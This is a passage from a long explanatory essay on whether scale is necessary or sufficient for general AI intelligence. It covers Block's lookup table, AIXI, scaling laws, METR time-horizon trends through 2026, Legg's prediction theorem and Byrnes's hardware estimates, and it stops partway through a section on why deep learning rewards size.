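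But a compact method may be very hard to find, as Moravec also thought. Aaronson credits Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program for passing the test might exist but take exponential resources to find.

### Would the table be intelligent?

Whether the table would behave intelligently is a separate question from whether it would *be* intelligent. Aaronson distinguishes the two and declines to say whether a compact program would have a mind while a table with the same behaviour would not. Several of Block's other critics take a position on this.

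Block credits Daniel Dennett with the proposal that the behavioural account should also require an intelligent system to avoid exponential growth in its search. This condition rules out the table. Block answered that adding it means conceding his conclusion, because it is a condition on the process inside the system. He also worried that human thinking may only postpone exponential growth for long enough to be useful, rather than avoid it.

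Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. If so, the example supports a form of behaviourism. The machine does behave differently from a person. It stops when its hour runs out, and in the tree version two judges who compared notes could discover that identical questions always got identical answers. But Block can lengthen the conversations or vary the replies, and it is hard to see how any finite list of such differences would satisfy someone who shares Block's intuition about the toaster.

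McDermott defends the possibility that the table is intelligent. He begins with a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and supposes that it is intelligent. Programmers sometimes speed up software by unrolling its loops, which means replacing an instruction to repeat an operation three times, for example, with three copies of the operation. For a conversation of at most an hour, one can unroll the whole model in this way, with a separate branch for each possible input. The result is Block's table, a vast tree of rules of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that". The behaviour stays the same throughout, and McDermott finds no plausible stage at which the intelligence disappears.

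This is ingenious, but the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show very much, since a heap of sand also stops being a heap at no particular grain. The argument also has a more specific problem. McDermott disqualifies any table that human actors have filled in because, he says, it only passes on the actors' thinking. But unrolling the model also requires a computer to work out each reply in advance, and it is not obvious why that table doesn't just pass on the model's thinking. He does establish that one can't settle the matter by pointing at the simple lookup step. The philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, who agree with Block, compare the machine to a person who can give square roots only by looking them up in a table, and McDermott replies that this treats one small part of the system as if it were the whole.

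The working definition of general intelligence requires competence at new tasks, and it is unclear whether the table meets it. The table would have a good answer to a puzzle that a judge invented on the spot, but the puzzle would not be new to the table, because its makers have already covered every puzzle that fits within its hour. On Chollet's definition, the table has no intelligence, because it never acquires a new skill.

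### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The lookup table leaves a serious gap in the argument that scale is sufficient. Almost every possible table of the required size contains gibberish, so someone who already knows what to say has to write a good one. Exhaustive search closes this gap because it finds answers from experience.

Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, is a method for predicting the next item in any sequence. It considers every possible computer program as a candidate explanation, discards those whose output disagrees with the sequence so far, and lets the rest vote on what comes next. Shorter programs get more weight. If x is the sequence so far, written in bits, then its total weight is

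M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives the approximation M(x) ≈ 2^−K(x). Here K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

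Suppose the sequence so far is 01 repeated ten times. One program prints 01 forever, and another prints it ten times and then only 1s. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the first one's weight, so the method assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing.

If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence goes on. The program always matches the bits seen so far, so M(x) never falls below 2^−1,000. The product of the probabilities that the method gave to the correct bits therefore never falls below 2^−1,000 either. Each probability of one half or less cuts that product at least in half, so more than 1,000 of them would push it below this bound.

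Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, treats every possible program as a candidate model of its environment and weights the candidates in the same way. For each course of action, it calculates the expected total reward across all the candidates that fit its experience. It takes the first step of the best course, observes the result and repeats the calculation. Hutter argues in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) that such an agent behaves optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he calls it "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

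The costs fall in a different place from those of Block's machine, which does almost no computing per reply but needs an impossible store. AIXI's definition fits on a page, and the impossible part is the computing. In fact no finite computer can run it exactly, whatever its size. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, and no general procedure can identify them all, so the agent can never finish checking its candidates. (This also puts it outside Legg's limit on how simple a general predictor can be, which applies only to computable ones.)

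Hutter therefore constructed a version that a computer could run in principle. It does better than any other agent limited to computation time t and space l, and its own computation time is of the order of

t × 2^l

The factor 2^l is roughly the number of different programs that fit into l bits. For competitors of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of program text, the factor is around 10^301. For competitors the size of Llama 3 8B, whose parameters take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, it has about 39 billion digits.

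### Why these results say nothing about feasible scale

If general intelligence means behaviour alone, the lookup table and the bounded version of AIXI both come close to proving that scale is sufficient. Bounded AIXI is the better example because nobody has to supply the answers in advance. If some agent of a given size and speed is good at most of what people do, then a search with enough computing power will do at least as well by Hutter's measure of performance. The search requires no discovery about language, vision or reasoning. That makes the result easy to establish, but it also means the result has no bearing on whether companies can reach general intelligence by training larger networks. A neural network that learns from text is a different method, which might need a different amount of scale or might not succeed at any scale.

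*The Scaling Hypothesis* raises this objection to its own position. Gwern concedes that a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to be intelligent, then asks whether text prediction might be another method like AIXI, which solves the problem in theory but needs a computer bigger than the universe. The answer depends on how quickly real models improve over the affordable range of parameters, data and compute, which can't be determined from information theory.

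The size of these constructions is not evidence that scale is necessary either. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would fill millions of hard drives, but a pocket calculator can do the same additions.

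## Whether a feasible amount of scale is enough

Networks that learn from text need far less memory or computation than a lookup table or an exhaustive search, but no theorem guarantees that they reach general intelligence at any scale. The best-known theoretical reason to expect that they will is based on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The Scaling Hypothesis* sets out this argument in detail, along with its author's doubts.

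### From predicting text to reasoning

What people write depends on things outside the text, such as cause and effect, where objects are and what other people know. A model can therefore predict the writing better if it represents those things. Gwern describes the order in which a model learns, using rough figures from small networks that predict one character at a time. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers the error to about 5 bits, and learning words lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a few sentences in a row can pass for human writing. Gwern estimates the error for people at about 0.7 bits.

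By that stage the model has learned the easy patterns. Its remaining errors include predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or treating a dead character as alive. It can remove these errors only by getting the situation right. To predict every text as well as a person could, a model would therefore have to reason about whatever people write about. Since more scale reliably lowers the error, enough scale should produce such a model. In a 2023 interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued similarly that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it.

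There is some direct evidence, though from a very small domain, that prediction can lead a network to represent what a text is about. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The believer cites a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a view of the board. Researchers could still reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internals.

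It is less clear that the remaining errors are mostly failures of reasoning. A model may fail to predict a word because it never learned a minor footballer's birthplace, or because nobody could have guessed the writer's choice. Gwern himself worried that a model might keep lowering its error by absorbing more facts without ever learning to reason. The argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a perfect predictor and implies little about what an imperfect one learns first.

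Human-level text prediction is also a poor test of whether a model has enough scale. Gwern's estimate of the human level rests on a guess, because he could find no measurement of how well people predict the kind of text used to test GPT-3. Patel's sceptic says that by 2023 models already predicted text better than people. If so, they had passed the human level while still making elementary mistakes, such as naming Tom Cruise's mother but failing to name her son. This combination is quite possible, since people are not very good at guessing exact words, and a model can beat them on average by using what it has learned about facts and phrasing.

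Gwern calls the pretraining argument logically impeccable but says it never convinced him, because it doesn't show that a model can feasibly reach the necessary prediction error. Whether one can depends on the cost of training it.

### What lower error costs

For models like GPT-3, the essay uses this curve:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

In the power law L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, L is the loss and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. Increasing compute a thousandfold would multiply the loss by 0.72, a cut of 28%. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.048), or about 1.9 million, times the compute.

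This curve has no floor, although even an ideal predictor would make some errors. The curve from Hoffmann and colleagues has a floor of 1.69, so no amount of scaling could reduce GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.00 by more than about 16%. If parameters and data grow in the best proportion, the avoidable loss, meaning the part above the floor, falls as C^−0.154, where C is compute and 0.154 is αβ/(α + β).

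| Increase in training compute | Cut in total loss (no floor) | Cut in avoidable loss (with floor) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 30% |
| 1,000 times | 28% | 65% |
| 1.9 million times | 50% | 89% |

The right-hand column is probably the better guide for the pretraining argument, because any understanding a model lacks must show up in its avoidable loss. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times the compute, which is much less forbidding.

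Gwern put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million in 2020. A thousandfold increase in compute would have cost $5 billion at the same prices, which a large company can afford. He thought matching human prediction would take roughly a two-million-fold increase, which he estimated would cost $10 trillion. That would fall to about $1 billion by 2038 if the cost of reaching a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months.

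Text is harder to obtain than compute, because cheaper chips do not increase the supply of human writing. When parameters and data grow in equal proportion, a thousandfold increase in compute requires about 32 times as much text. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, that is 44 trillion. A 1.9-million-fold increase in compute would require about 1.9 quadrillion tokens.

### Why a small cut in error can matter

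Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Gwern gives the example of a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle. A model that doesn't understand pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of loss, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it barely changes the average.

GPT-3 is a larger example. Its loss was only about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, 1.73 compared with about 2.3, but it gained the ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Gwern writes that the loss halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. GPT-3 is therefore a better example than he realised, because the new ability came with a smaller drop in loss.

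Small errors also add up over long tasks. If each step fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. Halving the failure rate raises that to 138 steps. But if the failure rate fell only as fast as the total loss in the first curve, a thousandfold increase in compute would lengthen the task a model could complete at even odds by just 39%. Lower average error alone therefore can't explain very rapid growth in the length of tasks that models complete.

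### The record to late 2026

The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown very rapidly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. METR (2026) estimated that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was down to 3.6 months by November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

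The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

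In October 2026 OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. OpenAI published a computer-checked version of the proof. Because the models could not have copied the proof from their training text, it is strong evidence against the idea that models only recombine what they have memorised. It does not show that their abilities are broad.

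Results are weaker where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

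AI agents also fall short on everyday professional work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's agents perform in its own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such in-house results with extrapolations from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in practice and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks and none met its standard for an employee.

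Most of these failures are at jobs an ordinary adult couldn't do either. They count heavily against the claim that AI can replace research staff, but much less against general intelligence in the working sense.

### What changed besides scale

If the increase from one hour to 27 hours came entirely from making fewer mistakes per step, with no ability to recover from them, the failure rate per step would have to fall 27-fold. This would take about 10³⁰ times the training compute if that rate fell in proportion to the total loss, and about two billion times even if it fell in proportion to the avoidable loss. Compute grew by far less than either amount in those 20 months. So either the errors that cause failures fall much faster than the average error, or most of the gain came from something else.

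Much of the recent progress probably came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics, where companies had concentrated this kind of training. It found no acceleration on another test, which models took without outside tools, but it had too little earlier data to be confident. The spread of reasoning models has also raised inference compute along with training compute. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's games depended on the software around the model, with no change to its parameters.

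Research effort is also growing, and some of it comes from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

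Larger training runs alone have looked less impressive. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted that by August 2025 companies had completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, without any very large jump in ability. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

Scale may still have been important. Reinforcement learning needs a model that is already good enough to succeed occasionally, as Patel's believer points out, and pretraining at scale supplies one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also raises the possibility that some better algorithms work only at large scale, in which case progress in methods would depend on compute. A test that isolated the effect of scale would train one unchanged recipe at several scales and compare the results on long tasks. METR's chart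 does not isolate it, because it compares products whose makers changed the recipe along the way.

How well the evidence supports the claim that scale is enough depends on which methods the claim covers. Scaling text prediction alone brought large gains up to roughly GPT-4, and it is unclear whether they would have continued. Combining pretraining with reinforcement learning and long reasoning has brought fast progress, with no clear ceiling yet on tasks whose answers can be checked. If every added method counted as more "scaling", the hypothesis would be almost impossible to refute.

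### The sceptics' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made this complaint about the hypothesis. In 2022 he argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws are observed regularities that might stop holding. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed. One of his main examples was xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made basic errors. But on the curve without a floor, 15 times the compute cuts the loss by only 12%, so the scaling law predicts roughly the modest improvement that Grok 3 showed. The example shows that small gains take large increases in compute, which supporters of scaling already accepted.

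Marcus was more accurate about where the next gains would come from. He predicted that extra reasoning time would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, and would be less effective on open-ended problems. The 2026 results fit that pattern fairly well. But his broader judgement, that companies were making mild improvements and nobody had managed a real leap, is now hard to reconcile with 27-hour tasks and the proof of the local smoothing conjecture.

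Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, used to argue that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs. If each token has some chance of going wrong, the chance that the whole answer is right shrinks exponentially with length. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a model can't notice and repair its mistakes, which current agents do routinely. His other argument, that text provides too little data for human-level intelligence, has held up better. He points out that a young child takes in far more data through the eyes than a model gets from reading, and he wants systems that learn how the physical world works largely from video. Success at proofs and software is weak evidence either way on this second argument.

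Sutskever's change of emphasis is perhaps more telling, because he had stated the pretraining argument so plainly. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, only with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, mainly because models generalise far worse than people. Patel's sceptic had made a similar point. A child who learns that the Sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a network has to be trained on the idea many times in many contexts. Unlike better scores on tasks that companies train for, tests on unfamiliar tasks at least partly address this objection. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in games without instructions suggests that the gap between models and people has narrowed.

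The sceptic's main argument in 2023 was that there was too little text. The sceptic predicted that high-quality language data would run out within a year, and that an AI able to write a good scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ FLOP, some 300 billion times GPT-3's training compute, and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. The sceptic added that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying ability, so there was no way round the shortage. That forecast is now out of date. Models are producing new mathematics with far less compute than that, largely because reinforcement learning did work where answers could be checked. The argument still holds for pretraining alone, where each further gain requires far more text. The believer replied that if only the size of the internet stood in the way, it would still be remarkable that so simple a method could work.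 This is a fair defence of the claim that scale is sufficient in principle, but it does not show that enough text is available.

There is still little evidence about tasks that a program can't grade. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish. If he is right, either a plateau or steady improvement in judgement could go unnoticed for some time.

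## Whether every possible method needs scale

The widest form of the necessity claim covers every possible program, including ones nobody has thought of. The failures of today's small models are poor evidence for it, because a future method might achieve far more with the same memory. Supporting it takes an argument that applies to all programs, and the best candidate is a theorem about prediction that Shane Legg published in 2006.

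### A sequence that always does the opposite

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) is about programs that predict each bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the bits before it. A predictor has learned a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data. He measures both sequences and predictors by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence or implements the predictor.

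The theorem is that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any predictor, p. Ask for its first guess and write down the opposite bit. Show p that bit, ask for its next guess and write down the opposite again. Continuing forever gives a sequence on which p is wrong every time.
2. A program not much longer than p can generate this sequence. It needs a copy of p and some fixed instructions for running p, flipping its guess and adding the result to the sequence. If those instructions take c bits, the sequence's complexity is at most p's complexity plus c.
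3. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn this one, so this one must have a complexity greater than n.
4. Therefore p's complexity plus c is greater than n, and p's complexity is greater than n − c.

Suppose a predictor guesses 1 first and then always guesses the last bit it saw, and each bit of a sequence is chosen to be the opposite of its guess. The first bit is 0. The predictor then guesses 0, so the second bit is 1, and it then guesses 1, so the third bit is 0. The sequence is 0101…, one of the simplest patterns, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

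A better predictor might repeat the bit before last, which would let it learn 0101… as well as 0000… and 1111…. But if it guesses 1 for each of the first two bits, the same procedure produces 00110011…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. We can keep patching the predictor to handle each new failure, but there will always be another sequence, hardly more complex than the patched predictor, that it can't learn.

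Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help the predictor, because the procedure can pick whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor then does no better than chance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces this trick to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Putnam's argument shows that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Legg's later theorem relates the size of a predictor to the size of the patterns it can learn.

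Legg also shows that the limit can't be much higher than n. Let h be the number of programs up to n bits long that print bits forever, and suppose a predictor has h built in. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. It then finds one whose first k bits match the sequence and predicts that program's next bit. Once it has enough data to rule out every wrong program, it stops making mistakes.

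Writing down h takes at most about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the instructions. So, ignoring constants, a predictor of roughly 1,000 bits is both necessary and sufficient for learning every sequence of complexity up to 1,000.

Such a predictor is hard to find because no general procedure can work out h. Legg also proves that, above some value of n, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even if it does. He puts that value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms. He concludes that people would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

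### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences built to defeat the predictor. People can't do this. A program of perhaps a few thousand bits can generate output that looks random, and hardly anyone watching it would ever work out the rule. And if a person's guesses follow a computable rule, some sequence contradicts every one of them. Since people are still generally intelligent, human-level generality doesn't require learning every such sequence, and it may need a far smaller program.

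The sequences that force a predictor to be large are also extremely hard to compute. Legg describes a short, fixed predictor that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It then predicts the next bit using the first program on its list whose output matches the bits so far. In the long run, it learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps for the nth bit. For the 100th bit, 2^n is about 10^30 steps. Legg calls the remaining sequences practically impossible to compute. If the patterns people deal with are easier to compute than that, the theorem gives no reason to think a learner with unlimited time must be large.

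No real learner has unlimited time. After 100 bits, the short predictor has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. At 10^18 steps a second, a computer would need about 10^25 times the age of the universe. The predictor also can't try a program until it has received at least as many bits as the program contains, so a pattern with a million-bit explanation would take at least a million bits of data and an infeasible amount of computing.

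A version of the theorem applies again when computing time is limited. Legg points out that his argument also covers measures of complexity that include computing time, since flipping a bit takes almost no time. If a predictor is both short and fast, then a short, fast program can generate the sequence that defeats it. A predictor that can learn everything such programs generate must therefore be long or slow. But this result is again about learning every sequence of some kind, which people don't manage either.

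According to Sterkenburg, a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. A small general system would need assumptions that suit the world people live in, and it would fail on patterns that seldom occur there. The number of bits those assumptions take up depends on what the world is like and can't be determined from a theorem about all sequences.

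### Three sizes that trade against each other

The question of how small a general system could be is ambiguous, because size can be measured in at least three ways, and a system can be tiny by one measure and enormous by another. One measure is the length of its *learning program*, the instructions that turn experience into skill. Another is the amount of *knowledge* it acquires, which a neural network stores mostly in its parameters. A third is the amount of *computing* it uses to learn and to give answers.

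| System | Learning program | Knowledge held | Computing per prediction or reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block's conversation table | None | About 10^7,500 entries | One lookup |
| Legg's short predictor | Very short | Only the bits seen so far | About 4^(n+1) steps after n bits |
| Llama 3 8B | Short compared with its parameters | 16 GB of parameters | 16 billion operations per token |

A short learning program can acquire a great deal of knowledge. Legg notes that a simple predictor can learn any repeating sequence, however long the repeated string is. If the string is a million random bits, the predictor's instructions might still fit on a page, but it has to keep the million bits in memory once it has learned them. Those bits come from the data, so nobody has to write them into the program.

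A system can also compute some facts instead of storing them, as when it adds numbers by the school method rather than looking up their sum in a table. It can't compute facts that are accidents of history, such as a stranger's telephone number, so it has to store them, look them up or do without them. If general intelligence requires many such facts, the system and its outside stores must together be large enough to hold them, whatever method the system uses.

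The computing needed for a given behaviour depends heavily on the method. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives the example of software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a processor speed of about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful imitation struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster than the console's processor. But in the 1990s, imitations with a few small errors were good enough to play the games and ran well on 25-megahertz PCs, so accepting those errors cut the required speed by a factor of more than 100.

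A system may also need to be much larger to acquire a body of knowledge easily than to hold it afterwards. In corrections he added in 2024, Byrnes suggested that a large network keeps track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case later evidence favours one of them, and that most of these are useless after training and can be discarded.

Universal Turing machines are an extreme case of trading size for time. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. A universal one can run any program written on its tape. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described one with seven states and four symbols. Its table has at most 28 entries, which fit into fewer than 200 bits. With enough tape and time, it could run Llama 3 8B, or any generally intelligent program that is possible.

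This doesn't yet make a small general system, because the program on the tape also counts towards the total size. But if the program is Legg's short predictor, the machine and its program are both tiny, and together they can learn a vast range of patterns. They need a hopelessly large amount of computing to do so, and moving back and forth along a tape for every small operation increases it further. So a small program probably can be very general if running time doesn't matter, but it remains uncertain whether such a program can also answer in a reasonable time.

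### A 286 and a home computer from 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has made some of the boldest claims that general intelligence could run on very little hardware. Byrnes quotes a conversation in which the researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much people could achieve on existing hardware with better algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually levelled out at AGI on a home computer from 1995, though he said getting fairly close to that might take people a hundred years, or a thousand.

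The claim about the 286 concerns what a designer far more capable than any person could do in principle, while the claim about the 1995 computer concerns what people could eventually find, allowing for centuries of work. Neither implies that anyone will soon build AGI on an old computer. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim.

Byrnes reports a critic's objection that a 286 is too slow to handle live video, because this takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame. The arithmetic supports this for video of ordinary quality. A 640 × 480 picture at 30 frames a second has about 9 million pixels a second, while a 286 running at 12 megahertz can execute at most 6 million instructions a second. But this only rules out processing such video live, not general intelligence, since blind people are generally intelligent and a system could use a smaller, slower picture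 or communicate only by text.

Byrnes makes a more serious objection about memory. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, so a program can't hold more information than that in working memory, however well it is written. He suspects the world is too complicated for a system to do what people do with so little stored knowledge. The program could save space by working things out afresh, but he thinks the chip is probably too slow for that. The objection is strong because a machine short of both memory and speed can't easily use one to make up for the other.

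It is hard to say whether 16 megabytes is too little. It would hold about 8 million parameters at 16 bits each, roughly a thousandth of Llama 3 8B. But if an adult knows 40,000 words and each takes 1,000 bits to store, the vocabulary takes up only 5 megabytes. Byrnes guessed in 2023 that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, and later felt safer saying 100 gigabytes, but a person could forget most of what they know and still be generally intelligent. A 286 could also read more data from a disk, but then the disk should count as part of the system.

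The same objection applies to the 1995 computer more than one might expect, because home computers of that time typically had only 8 or 16 megabytes of memory. They were far faster than a 286 and usually had a disk of several hundred megabytes, so there is more scope for trading speed against storage. Still, nobody has shown how to do it, and it seems fair to treat Yudkowsky's figures as guesses about how good algorithms could get.

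### A simple core that nobody has found

Byrnes thinks general intelligence needs little hardware by today's standards. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run such a system at human speed. The system would have to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and his estimate allowed for three years of improvements after the basic method became widely known.

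Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. He thinks companies make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and engineering, and then wrongly conclude that intelligence requires them.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, science, computers and rockets using basically one brain design, although none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. People can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brains. The design must also be simple enough to fit in the genome. Byrnes thinks the key part is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. There are dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works.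 If one were complete and correct, he argues, people could turn it into a program able to do whatever the cortex does. He concludes that there must be a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet written down.

Byrnes guesses that this method could also *train* a human-level system on about one gaming card, with less than a thousandth of the computing that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his figure is below 2 × 10²², or about a sixteenth of what GPT-3 took. At the speed he gives for an RTX 4090, this would take nearly eight years. Elsewhere he suggests that training on a single card might take many months, which implies even less computing.

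A simple core wouldn't imply that small hardware is enough. The genome argument concerns the length of the learning program, whereas a graphics card limits how much a system can know and compute. Legg's short predictor has a very simple core but is still useless on any computer. The hardware estimate needs separate support, which Byrnes gets by comparing the card with the brain.

Deep learning may already be a simple core of this kind. In the comments on the essay, one critic of Byrnes estimates that a 30-page guide could explain much of what makes modern language models work. Another argues that people overlook this because they expect the secret of intelligence to be something they don't yet understand. This critic adds that several quite different network designs match but don't clearly beat the transformer, the standard design for language models, which suggests that most gains come from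 scale. A third commenter replies that the designs might share a bottleneck because they all belong to the same general approach. This objection seems right, since comparing similar methods reveals little about very different ones.

The most obvious reply to Byrnes is that if a much better method existed, someone would have found it by now. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly, years after they became possible. But it does happen, and his examples include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. Suitcases are not a very good comparison, because hardly anyone was trying to improve them, while thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for better learning algorithms.

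Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, is a better comparison. Byrnes points out that people were confused about it for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple and elegant framework. He adds that many mathematical proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find. Capable people can certainly fail for a long time to find a solution that exists. Fermat's last theorem, stated in about 1637, had no proof until Andrew Wiles published one in 1995, but his proof is long and difficult, so it is not an example of a simple answer that everyone had missed.

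Byrnes also argued that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is evidence against that limit, but not against the possibility of a simpler method, because the success of one method that uses a lot of compute doesn't show that every method must.

A more careful objection in the same discussion is that a new method would probably arrive in pieces. Evolution improves brains through small changes that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm may consist of about 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found only some of them would have a weaker or much more expensive AI. Another commenter replies that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone copying a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the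 last part is in place. Byrnes likewise expects nothing impressive until the work is nearly complete.

It is hard to know which is more likely without knowing what the parts are. The first critic expects early versions to need huge computer clusters. He or she thinks a system able to automate much of AI research would run on such a cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Even Byrnes, when he listed ways his 2023 estimate could be badly wrong, thought the most likely was that researchers would miss a principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with brute force.

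## Why present deep learning rewards size

A weaker version of the necessity claim allows that better methods may exist but covers only the ones developers know now. These methods use networks, nearly all of them transformers, that learn by predicting text and then train further on answers and problems. Among these networks, more parameters clearly help. A larger network fits text more closely, holds more facts, learns certain skills more reliably and does more computation per token. It is much less clear that any of these advantages implies a minimum size for general intelligence.

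### Error that more data cannot remove

The scaling law's parameter term, A/N^α, remains however much data a model gets. Hoffmann and colleagues explain it by pointing out that transformers of a given size can represent only some of the possible ways to predict text, and even the best of these does worse than an ideal predictor. With unlimited data, the published constants give these minimum losses:

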